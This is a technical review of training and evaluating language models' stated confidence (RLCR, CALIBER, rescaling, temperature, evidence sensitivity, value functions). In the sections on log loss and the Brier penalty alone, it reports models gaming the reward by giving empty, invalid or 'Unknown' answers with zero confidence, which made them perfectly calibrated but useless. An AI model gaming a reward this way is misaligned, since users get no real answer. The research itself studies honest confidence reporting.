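A stated confidence can match the success rate even if the model never inspects its own state. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that people rarely know the founding years of small towns but usually know capital cities, so it states 10% confidence on the first kind of question and 95% on the second. If its answers are correct at those rates, the numbers are accurate as frequencies. The frequency reading requires only this match, however the model produced the numbers, while the credence reading requires them to report a state of the model.

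Knowing which questions are generally harder is not enough to make a model's stated confidence accurate. Suppose a strong model answers two questions correctly 90% and 60% of the time, and a weak model 50% and 20% of the time. If both state 90% and 60%, both rank the questions correctly, but the weak model's confidence is 40 percentage points too high on each. Barkan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their programming tests.

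The order can also differ between models, as it did for the two that Finlay and colleagues tested on GPQA and TriviaQA. A stated confidence must therefore reflect something about the particular model, which the model could learn from a record of its graded answers rather than by introspection.

Another model can learn from the same record. Xiao and colleagues trained a combined predictor with 8 billion weights, and its AUROC on MMLU was 0.265 higher than that of Llama3-70B's own P(True). Both judged responses that Llama had already written, so this comparison concerns answer-level probability. There is only weak evidence that models predict their own success rates better than other predictors do. Someone who has graded answers from a model may therefore learn more about its success rate from those answers than from asking the model.

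## Training the stated number to match success

Developers can also use graded answers to train the model to state confidence that matches its record. Suppose the training reward is highest when stated confidence equals the probability of being correct. A model that has learned to earn the highest possible reward will then state that probability, so readers can correctly take the number as its chance of success. In practice, training gets fairly close to this on questions similar to those used in training, and much less close on others.

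### A reward for accuracy and honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the stated confidence makes no difference to it. Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence, in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

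R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is the grade (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and q is the stated confidence. A correct answer given 80% confidence scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A wrong answer scores −0.64 if the model gave it 80% confidence, but only −0.01 if the model gave it 10%.

Now suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. The grade is worth p on average. The penalty is the Brier score, which averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

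p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated number affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p, so stating q = p is best whatever answer the model gives. The reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. It cannot gain by deliberately answering wrong and stating 0%, because that earns 0, and any answer with some chance of being right earns more when q = p.

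The reward for correctness is essential because without it, a model that states its true probability p of being correct would receive −p(1 − p) on average, which is 0 whether the answer is certainly wrong or certainly right. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but with zero accuracy.

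### Why log loss can favour a wrong answer

Other proper scoring rules also make honesty the best policy, but some of them spoil the incentive to answer well. Log loss scores the confidence as ln q if the answer is correct and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Adding the reward of 1 for correctness, an honest model expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.5 the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while for p = 0 it is 0. A model with a 50% chance of being right would therefore earn more reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%. Doubling the Brier penalty causes a milder form of the same problem. The table gives the expected reward for an honest model under each rule.

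| Probability of being correct | RLCR | Doubled Brier penalty | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under log loss, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward than an honest attempt when the probability p of answering correctly is below about 0.65. With the doubled Brier penalty, the threshold is 0.5. RLCR has no such threshold because it weights the Brier penalty and the reward for correctness equally, but any heavier penalty would create one.

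Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a toy task, where a model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and had to predict the next one. Trained with log loss, the model soon gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. With the Brier penalty, it made real predictions and got 34.4% right. They saw no such collapse on HotpotQA, where the model trained with log loss answered 59.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

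Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find it on real questions. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed two source paragraphs at random. Its accuracy depended heavily on the reward:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
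| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log loss with correctness | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

As the theory predicts, the relative loss was largest on the hard questions, because an honest attempt at those earns the least reward. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero with either of the two faulty rewards, while on the unmodified HotpotQA it hardly changed.

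Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that have the same optimum as RLCR but penalize errors in one direction more than in the other. One gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The expected reward is q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = p. When p is 0.5, stating 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.055, while stating 0.3 lowers it by only 0.032, so overconfidence is penalized more. Models generally ended up less overconfident under rewards of this kind than under rewards that penalized overconfidence less. All these rewards would have produced the same stated numbers if training had reached the optimum, so the differences are good evidence that it usually stops short.

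### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed both paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and one of the two from another third, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed its uncertainty in writing, and then stated its confidence. The table compares this model with the untrained model, a model trained only on correctness, and a classifier, which is a separate language model that the researchers trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

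| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on six other sets | AUROC on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Answers the model marked 70% were right about 70% of the time. Its stated confidence improved less at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.24 for a model that always stated 62%, its overall accuracy. Much of the gain therefore came from lowering the model's general level of confidence to match its accuracy, although the model did use a wide range of numbers.

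The average ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets is less than half that of the correctness-only model, but still large. A reader who took the model's stated confidence literally would typically be off by about 20 percentage points. Damani and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single dataset. The correctness-only model stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where it got about 90% right.

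Training on mathematics gave a similar result. Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. The gains also depended on the model. On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the researchers asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty in the same way, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09.

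RLCR grades each stated number against the answer it accompanies, so it should train the model to state the probability that the particular answer is correct, not its success rate on the question. As expected, the trained model's confidence varied noticeably more across 16 different responses to the same question than across 16 assessments of a single response. If the confidence had reflected only the success rate, it would have varied equally little in both cases.

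### Choosing the target

A developer who wants the model to state its success rate on the question can change what the number has to match. Training usually samples a group of N rollouts per question, which makes several targets available:

- the grade of the rollout that contains the number, as in RLCR
- the average grade of the whole group, which estimates the success rate
- a mixture of the two, which Ma and colleagues introduced
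- the agreement rate, which needs no reference answer

If the model states its confidence before it answers, the grade of its own rollout and the group average have the same optimum. Let s be the success rate and q the stated number, and assume that writing the number does not itself change the answer. The expected squared error is

(q − s)² + s(1 − s) for the single grade

(q − s)² + s(1 − s)/N for the group average

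Both are smallest at q = s and differ only in noise. With a success rate of 0.5 and eight rollouts, the noise term is 0.25 for the single grade and 0.03 for the group average. The single grade is therefore much noisier but has the right optimum, although Finlay and colleagues describe it as mismatched with pre-answer confidence. With either one, a model that cannot tell two questions apart does best to state their average success rate, so even perfect training makes the number right only on average over such questions.

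After the answer, the choice matters much more. The group average includes the current answer's own grade with a weight of only 1/N, and the other N − 1 grades average s whatever this answer looks like. For an answer with an answer-level probability of a, the group target therefore averages

(a + (N − 1)s)/N

With eight rollouts, a success rate of 0.5 and an answer that is 90% likely to be correct, this is (0.9 + 7 × 0.5)/8 = 0.55. The table shows the confidence that each target trains the model to state for a good and a bad answer to such a question.

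| Target | Answer that is 90% likely to be correct | Answer that is 10% likely to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Its own grade | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Equal mixture, N = 8 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Group average, N = 8 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Group average, N = 32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Averaging over the group therefore removes most of the information about the particular answer, and larger groups remove more. Wang and colleagues prove that the success rate is still the best single number for a question when the group average is mixed in, but this does not imply that a mixture teaches the right number for each response.

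The agreement rate has a different weakness. A model that answers "Sydney" in seven of ten samples when asked for the capital of Australia would learn to state 70% confidence in that wrong answer. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* measures how often the most common answer is correct at each level of agreement, and trains the model to state that accuracy instead of the raw agreement rate. If answers with 70% agreement were right 60% of the time, the label for all of them would be about 60%. This conversion still requires reference answers, and "Sydney" still gets the same label as a correct answer with equal agreement.

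The method worked well on new questions from the training subjects. For GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, the ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and the AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76, while accuracy stayed about the same. Gains were smaller on medical and legal questions outside the training set. Training the model to state a number did not reliably help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training it to make that choice did not reliably improve its stated numbers. A model with one general estimate of its own success should be able to use it for both tasks, so the training seems to have taught something narrower.

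### CALIBER and its two confidences

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, rewards a model for matching the confidence it states before answering to the group average, and the confidence it states after answering to that answer's own grade. The total reward adds these two parts to one for a correct answer and one for the right format, all weighted equally.

Training all of this together from the start failed because the reward for the first number was too weak. The training algorithm compares each rollout's total reward with the average for its group. Suppose the success rate on a question is 0.6, and nearly every rollout begins with "0.95". A rollout that begins with "0.90" gains only 0.03 over the others, whereas a correct answer gains 1 over a wrong one. Differences in correctness therefore outweighed differences in the first number, which soon took only a handful of values. Finlay and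 colleagues added a warm-up that rewarded only the first number and the format. The warm-up took 400 of the 500 training steps for the model with 7 billion weights and 100 for the one with 30 billion.

CALIBER's developers compared it with simplified versions of earlier methods, marked "lite" in the table, which they trained on the same mathematics problems. CALIBER's scores in the table are for the number stated after the answer.

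| Method | Number stated | Target | ECE, 7 billion | AUROC, 7 billion | ECE, 30 billion | AUROC, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | After | Own grade | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | After | Group average | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| DCPO-lite | After | Equal mixture | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CoCA-lite | Before | Group average | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
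| CALIBER | Before and after | One for each | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER was clearly the best calibrated for the smaller model. For the larger one, several methods were about equally well calibrated. Accuracy was 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points lower than after training on correctness alone.

COREA-lite separated right from wrong answers well, although its target should remove most of what is specific to an answer. This is consistent with the derivation, because a model can reach a high AUROC by recognising hard questions, and the group average measures difficulty with less noise than a single grade. An AUROC within each question would test the derivation, but Finlay and colleagues don't report one.

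CoCA-lite is the most direct attempt to make a model state its success rate, since the model states one number before answering and that number is trained on the group average. The reward is highest when the number equals the success rate on each question, but the 30-billion-weight model learned little more than its average. It stated nearly the same number for every question, and that number happened to match its accuracy on mathematics. On SimpleQA, where the model got 5% right, the ECE was 0.756.

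### Swapping the targets

To test whether it matters which number gets which target, Finlay and colleagues trained another model with the targets swapped. They trained its first number to match the rollout's own grade and its second to match the group average. The table compares the ECE of this model's second number with CALIBER's ECE and that of the best single-number method.

| Model | Question set | Best single number | Swapped targets | CALIBER |
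|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | BigMathDigits | 0.059 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| 7 billion | GPQA | 0.127 | 0.123 | 0.093 |
| 7 billion | TriviaQA | 0.121 | 0.128 | 0.082 |
| 7 billion | SimpleQA | 0.464 | 0.529 | 0.296 |
| 30 billion | BigMathDigits | 0.023 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| 30 billion | GPQA | 0.090 | 0.143 | 0.025 |
| 30 billion | TriviaQA | 0.119 | 0.256 | 0.111 |
| 30 billion | SimpleQA | 0.374 | 0.536 | 0.399 |

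On the mathematics problems used for training, swapping the targets gave the smaller model a slightly better ECE, Brier score (0.126 against 0.130) and accuracy (79.3% against 78.0%), but a worse AUROC (0.790 against 0.806). The larger model did clearly worse with swapped targets. On the three other sets, CALIBER had the lower ECE in all six comparisons, often by a wide margin.

This is fairly good evidence that the own-grade target is better for post-answer confidence, at least on unfamiliar questions. A difference in warm-up weakens the comparison, since the swapped model's warm-up rewarded correct answers along with calibration and CALIBER's did not. The experiment gives almost no evidence about which target is better for confidence stated before the answer, because Finlay and colleagues scored only post-answer confidence.

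The number that CALIBER trained to match the success rate therefore has no direct test. For the larger model, this number averaged about 0.9 on every question set. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the number's ECE must have been at least 0.11 on BigMathDigits and 0.83 on SimpleQA. The number's average also hardly differed between problems the model went on to solve and problems it got wrong (0.94 and 0.91 on BigMathDigits).

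The smaller model did better on mathematics, where the gap was only 0.03. Its first number averaged 0.79 before correct answers and 0.63 before wrong ones, so it helped predict which problems the model could solve. But the longer warm-up makes it hard to say whether the model's size or the schedule made the difference. CALIBER's good results therefore support reading the second number as the probability that the answer is correct, but give much less support to reading the first as a success rate.

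### Too few numbers to learn from

Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model writes, and the models Wang and colleagues measured wrote only a few high numbers at first. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards a number is proportional to how often the model already writes it. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some group of answers, but writes "95%" for 99 in 100 of them and "30%" for the other. Writing "30%" gets 0.42 more reward on average, so the push towards it is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model wrote each number half the time, the push would be about 25 times as strong.

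When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not improve. Throughout training, the model mostly stated one of a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, they first trained the model on examples with a broader range of numbers. They sampled 50 responses to each question and replaced the confidence stated in each response with a number halfway between that response's grade and the average grade for the question. Since 61% of these labels were 0 or 1, they then drew the same number of examples for each label. The model learned the reasoning only from correct responses, but the confidence labels from all of them.

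Starting RLCR from this model lowered the average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics sets and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets from other subjects. AUROC and accuracy rose on both. The preparatory training alone was not enough, because it lowered the AUROC on other subjects from 0.657 to 0.612.

Fan and colleagues found the same shortage of values. In their tests on mathematics and programming, the trained models that wrote their confidence as text used so few values that a user could set only 10 to 22 different thresholds for accepting an answer. Their own method replaces the written number with the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains that directly, much as Li and colleagues trained the probability of a letter. This gave 372 usable thresholds in mathematics and 932 in programming, as well as better calibration in most comparisons. They also tried replacing the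 other models' written numbers with their expected values. That improved the AUROC in every case but did not close the gap in calibration, so the written numbers were poorly calibrated as well as coarse. The drawback of their method is that the model no longer states its confidence as part of its answer.

### A failure and its repair

Training on examples can also leave a model stating too few different numbers. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how consistently it answered a question. He published the plan, including the rule for stopping, before collecting the results. The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The label therefore estimates how often the model is right, not how often its answers agree, despite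 the word "self-consistency" in the title.

Under the plan, training used only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. Almost all of these had high labels. After training, the model stated near-maximum confidence as often as before. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the experiment failed under the published rule.

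Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, including the 729 on which none of the ten answers was correct. The AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774, but accuracy again fell by 7.5 percentage points. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled labels stayed at an AUROC of 0.501, so the rise must have come from the information in the labels. The result needs replication because this experiment was not part of the published plan and used only one model and one training run.

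The repaired model used practically only two numbers:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |

Cacioli attributes this to the labels, since 85% of the training questions had either no correct answers or ten. Running the model at temperature 0 probably contributed too. Training on examples teaches a model how often each label occurs, but at temperature 0 it always writes the most probable one. If three out of four similar-looking questions are labeled 95% and the fourth is labeled 5%, the best estimate of the success rate is 72.5%, but the model will write "95%" every time. RLCR avoids this because its penalty is lowest when the model states the average.

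### Rescaling the number instead

Anyone with graded answers can correct such a model without further training by replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy of the answers given at that confidence. For the repaired Gemma, "95%" becomes 77% and "5%" becomes 22%. On these questions, the substitution reduces the ECE from about 0.18 to zero. This method takes far less compute than reinforcement learning and can work very well by the usual measure. *Calibrate-Then-Act* reports that rescaling with labelled data lowered the ECE on PopQA from 0.618 to 0.029.

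Rescaling cannot add information. If it keeps the numbers in the same order and doesn't merge any, the AUROC stays the same. If a model writes "95%" after every answer, rescaling can make its ECE perfect but doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. Rescaling also depends on the questions used to fit it. Moon found that a calibration fitted on TriviaQA did badly on PopQA.

Gemma's "95%" is a label for a group of answers, like the phrase "almost certain" in the experiments by Tian and colleagues, and someone has to measure the group's accuracy before the label can be read as a success rate. The measured figure, 77%, is how often Gemma was right across all the questions in the group. Before training, Gemma's success rate on most questions was close to 0 or 1. If that was still true afterwards, the "95%" group consisted mainly of questions it nearly always got right and questions it nearly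 always got wrong, and its success rate was 77% on hardly any of them.

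## Which policy the number describes

Someone who reads "80%" as a success rate needs to know which policy it describes. Even if a chat model's weights stay the same, its success rate on a question can change when a user turns on web search, pastes in a document or limits how long the model may reason. The success rate also depends on the grader.

### What fixes the success rate

| What changes | How the success rate can change | What the model could know when it states its confidence |
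|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training may teach the model an answer or make it forget one | Only what training has built into the new weights |
| Temperature | A lower setting usually pushes it towards 0 or 1 | Nothing, unless the prompt gives the setting |
| Instructions | "Answer in one word" rules out written reasoning | The instructions in its prompt |
| Reasoning budget | A low limit cuts off long solutions | Only a limit that the prompt mentions |
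| Tools | A search may return the answer or a false claim | Which tools it has, and any results so far |
| Evidence in the prompt | A decisive document makes success likely | The evidence itself |
| Grader | A stricter rule rejects more answers | Usually nothing |

The prompt that asks for a model's confidence often differs from the one that asks for its answer. Li and colleagues asked models for the probability that they "could answer the task correctly" with the information available. To collect the answers, the researchers switched reasoning off and asked for only the final answer, in at most 100 characters for one set of questions. The confidence prompt mentioned none of these limits, so a model that assumed it could reason first might sensibly have stated a higher number.

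The confidence prompt didn't include the grading rules either. The grader rejected a diagnosis that named only the broader category of disease in medical exam cases, but accepted a year in place of an exact date for factual questions. Training can teach a model such rules indirectly. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact string matching, so their reward trained the model to predict how often its answers would match exactly. With a more lenient grader, the same stated confidences would be too low.

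Xia and colleagues propose that confidence in a fixed answer should stay the same when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. They found that methods with good calibration often fail to meet this requirement. It suits the answer-level probability, because the answer is the same under every wording. A success rate may legitimately change, since rewording the prompt can lead the model to give different answers.

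### Temperature

At temperature 0, every rollout on a question is identical, apart from the small hardware effects that Thinking Machines measured. Either all of them are correct or none are, so the success rate is 1 or 0.

The table shows how temperature affects a question with a one-token answer, where the model splits its probability between the right answer and one wrong answer.

| Temperature | Success rate if the right answer has probability 0.3 at temperature 1 | Success rate if it has probability 0.7 |
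|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Lowering the temperature helps on one question and hurts on the other. The effect is harder to predict when the model reasons, because picking the most probable token at every step may not lead to the answer that sampling gives most often.

At temperature 0, "80%" can't be an accurate success rate on any single question, but it can still be an accurate frequency across questions or a reasonable degree of belief. Kadavath and colleagues, Nakkiran and colleagues, and Li and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1, Matta and colleagues mainly at 0.5, and Kale at 0. Their results therefore describe different policies, even where the models and questions overlap.

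A model doesn't seem to know its own sampling temperature. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to estimate its temperature. Gemini usually replied that it had no such setting, and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. They then had it write a short sentence about elephants and infer the temperature from that sentence. They count a correct report reached this way as a minimal form of introspection.

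In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence. They also judged sentences that they and the other models had written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures. They did no better than chance, and no better on their own sentences than on another model's. So unless the prompt gives the temperature, the best a model can do is state a probability averaged over the settings that people use.

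### Evidence in the prompt

Evidence is easier for the model to take into account because the model can read it. Li and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence before answering changes with the evidence as much as its success rate does. They call each combination of a question and the available evidence an evidence state. They kept the answering model frozen, so any difference in success rate between two states of the same question came from the evidence. They estimated the success rate for each state from ten answers sampled at temperature 1.

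The questions came from three sets. In MIMIC, which contains real emergency admissions, the model chooses among four abdominal diseases. In MedQA, which contains medical exam cases, it names the diagnosis. The prompts for both sets combined the patient's history with different selections of examination findings, scans and other tests. The questions from the third set, MuSiQue, take three steps to answer, with one supporting paragraph for each step. Related but unhelpful paragraphs replaced any supporting paragraphs that were left out, so the number of paragraphs did not reveal how much useful evidence the prompt contained.

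Li and colleagues require confidence to be calibrated across all the evidence states and sensitive to evidence. If a scan raises the success rate on a case from 0.2 to 0.8, confidence should also rise by 0.6.

They prove that the mean squared error of a set of confidences is the sum of two parts. For a single question with several evidence states, the formula is

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

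Here, an error is the confidence minus the success rate. The first part measures whether confidence is too high or too low for the question overall. The second part is zero only if confidence rises and falls exactly as much as the success rate does. The table applies the formula to a case where the success rate is 0.2 without the scan and 0.8 with it.

| Confidence without the scan | Confidence with the scan | Squared average error | Variance of the errors | Mean squared error |
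|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The model in the first row is perfectly calibrated over the two states, because the states where its confidence is 0.5 have an average success rate of 0.5. It still has the largest error, because its confidence does not change with the scan.

The next table compares stated confidence with SuffiCE, the estimator that Li and colleagues trained to match the measured success rates. Its estimate is the probability of replying "A" (answer now) rather than "S" (seek more information). The Brier score here is the mean squared difference from the measured success rate, not from a single grade. The change correlation measures how closely changes in confidence follow changes in success when a question gains evidence.

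| Model | Questions | Brier score, stated | Brier score, SuffiCE | Change correlation, stated | Change correlation, SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | MIMIC | 0.131 | 0.105 | 0.247 | 0.474 |
| Kimi K2.6 | MedQA | 0.162 | 0.141 | 0.374 | 0.467 |
| Kimi K2.6 | MuSiQue | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.412 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MIMIC | 0.112 | 0.080 | 0.222 | 0.447 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MedQA | 0.174 | 0.091 | 0.355 | 0.489 |
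| Qwen3.8-27B | MuSiQue | 0.203 | 0.092 | 0.345 | 0.717 |

Stated confidence responded to the evidence in roughly the right way, but weakly. Changes in stated confidence accounted for 5% to 17% of the variation in changes in the success rate, compared with 20% to 51% for SuffiCE. Sampling noise lowers all these percentages. For Kimi on MIMIC, the measured success rate changed by at most 0.1, or one answer in ten, in about three quarters of the comparisons. Noise affects the Brier scores much less, because a perfect estimator would score between 0.003 and 0.008 on average, depending on the questions.

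SuffiCE also had substantial errors. Its changes in confidence differed from the changes in success by 0.18 to 0.29 on average for these two models, compared with 0.18 to 0.40 for stated confidence.

In one MedQA case, a two-day-old boy vomits bile and has passed no stool since birth. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, a disorder of the nerves in the bowel. Qwen3.5-9B was right in two of ten attempts with the history alone, four with an X-ray added, and all ten once it also had the biopsy. Before training, the estimator's confidence in a correct answer, measured as its probability of replying "A", was at least 0.96 in all three conditions. After training, it was 0.50, 0.51 and 0.97. The estimator had learned to give a high probability only when the biopsy was included, although 0.50 was still far too high for the history alone.

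A model can have all the evidence it needs and still answer incorrectly. One MuSiQue question asks when the people who first imported slaves to New York came to the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. With all three supporting paragraphs in the prompt, the same Qwen model answered correctly in three of ten attempts. SuffiCE gave 0.34, and the untrained probability was 0.96. A person might reasonably call the evidence sufficient, but the success rate depends on how this model uses it. Averaged over all MedQA test states, success rates ranged from 0.44 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.71 for Kimi.

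Training on the same question with different evidence was important. When Li and colleagues trained the 9-billion-weight Qwen model on complete evidence only, for the same number of steps, its change correlation on MuSiQue was 0.532 instead of 0.666. An estimator trained this way can learn which questions are hard, but its training includes no examples of what happens when evidence is missing.

The estimates also depended on the kind of question used in training. An estimator trained on MedQA ranked MIMIC cases better than the untrained model did, but its Brier score was worse (0.167 against 0.124). Success is much more common on MIMIC, and the estimator's confidence stayed close to the success rate on MedQA.

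A model can learn to report another model's success rate. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on Kimi's success rates without showing it Kimi's answers. On all three question sets, Qwen's Brier score was at least as good as that of a Kimi model trained to predict its own success rates. Qwen's stated confidence therefore described Kimi's policy rather than its own.

### Training that changes the policy

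Li and colleagues froze the answering model and trained a copy of it to state the confidence, so the success rates the copy had to match stayed the same. If a single model learns both to answer and to state its confidence, every update can change the success rate that its stated confidence should match.

Damani and colleagues dealt with this by grading fresh answers throughout training. Their model's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from about 40% to 62% during training, and it ended up well calibrated on these questions. If they had instead measured the untrained model's success rates once and used them as fixed labels, the labels would have averaged about 40%, and a model that learned them perfectly would have ended up underconfident by about 22 percentage points on average. They suggest that adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improved may also have helped the model's calibration carry over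 to new kinds of questions, but they did not test this separately.

Zeng and colleagues computed labels from the initial model and kept them fixed for most of their tasks, including the one in which a model predicts its own accuracy, because recomputing labels during training takes a lot of compute. They reported no significant loss from this, but they tested it on a different task, in which the model predicts how often an edit to the prompt will change its answer. In supervised training on that task, the AUROC was 0.731 with the original labels and between 0.718 and 0.725 with five schedules for refreshing them. They explain that the model's answers had changed too little after about 250 steps for new labels to matter.

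In reinforcement learning, refreshing the labels lowered the AUROC from 0.700 to between 0.506 and 0.665. If the model's behaviour had hardly changed, the new labels should have nearly matched the old ones and done no harm. Something else about the refreshing procedure probably caused the drop, so this comparison is weak evidence of how much outdated labels harm results.

Fixed labels would probably do more harm in other settings. Zeng and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Their reward also depended on the model's predictions about itself, so it did not directly push the model to change its answers to the underlying questions. Damani and colleagues rewarded correct answers, and the success rate rose by more than half. Fixed labels are therefore a reasonable shortcut when training barely affects the answers, but not when its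 purpose is to improve them.

Further training can also make a model's stated confidence outdated. If a developer calibrates a model and then trains it further on programming, its success rate on programming questions may rise while its stated confidence still reflects its earlier success rate.

### Tasks with many steps

Many tasks take a model dozens of steps, and its chance of success can change with each step. Suppose a model repairing a program opens the right file half the time. Its probability of success is 0.9 if it opens the right file and 0.1 if it opens the wrong one. Its chance of success is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 before it opens a file, and either 0.9 or 0.1 afterward.

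These probabilities also depend on what the policy will do later. If the model could run tests that sometimes revealed the mistake, its chance after opening the wrong file might be 0.5 instead of 0.1, and its chance at the start would then be 0.7. The right confidence would differ between the two cases even if the model had done the same things so far.

In reinforcement learning, this quantity is given by the value function, which is the expected total reward from some point onwards under a given policy. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end and 0 for failure, the value is the probability of success.

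*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) connects this function to calibration. It defines a sequential Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a prediction made after t steps and the final outcome, and its theorem states that the policy's value function minimises this score. When the outcome is success or failure, this follows from the ordinary Brier score, which is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true probability, in this case the probability that the policy will succeed given everything that has happened so far. In tasks that give rewards along the way, the best prediction of the total is the reward already collected plus the expected future reward.

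When a language model answers a question, the value at the start is its success rate, and the value after the complete response is the answer-level probability. Confidence before and after answering therefore estimate the same function at two points. The models trained by Finlay and colleagues used some of the information that appears during the response. On every question set, their confidence rose more, or fell less, over correct responses than over wrong ones.

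The theorem suggests temporal-difference training, which compares each prediction with the next one and only the last prediction with the outcome. Monte Carlo training compares every prediction with the outcome. Suppose the model in the repair example opens the right file but still fails, as happens in one in ten attempts that get that far. Monte Carlo training would push its initial prediction towards 0. Temporal-difference training would push it towards about 0.9, the prediction for having opened the right file, which already draws on many other attempts. This target is less noisy, but it can be misleading early in training, when the next prediction may itself be wrong.

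Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested temporal-difference training on models that control robot arms. A small separate network took the probabilities of the robot's actions as input and predicted success. For OpenVLA, one of these models, the method lowered the network's Brier score on new tasks from 0.344 to 0.192 with a real robot, and from 0.206 to 0.197 in simulation. Some other combinations showed no gain. The loss also changed from cross-entropy to squared error, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

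The experiments show how to estimate a value function, but not whether a language model can report one, because the robots did not state their confidence. The experiments also show why the probability of a single action is a poor substitute for a value function. A robot moving with an empty gripper might open or close it at random, each with probability one half, and still succeed every time.

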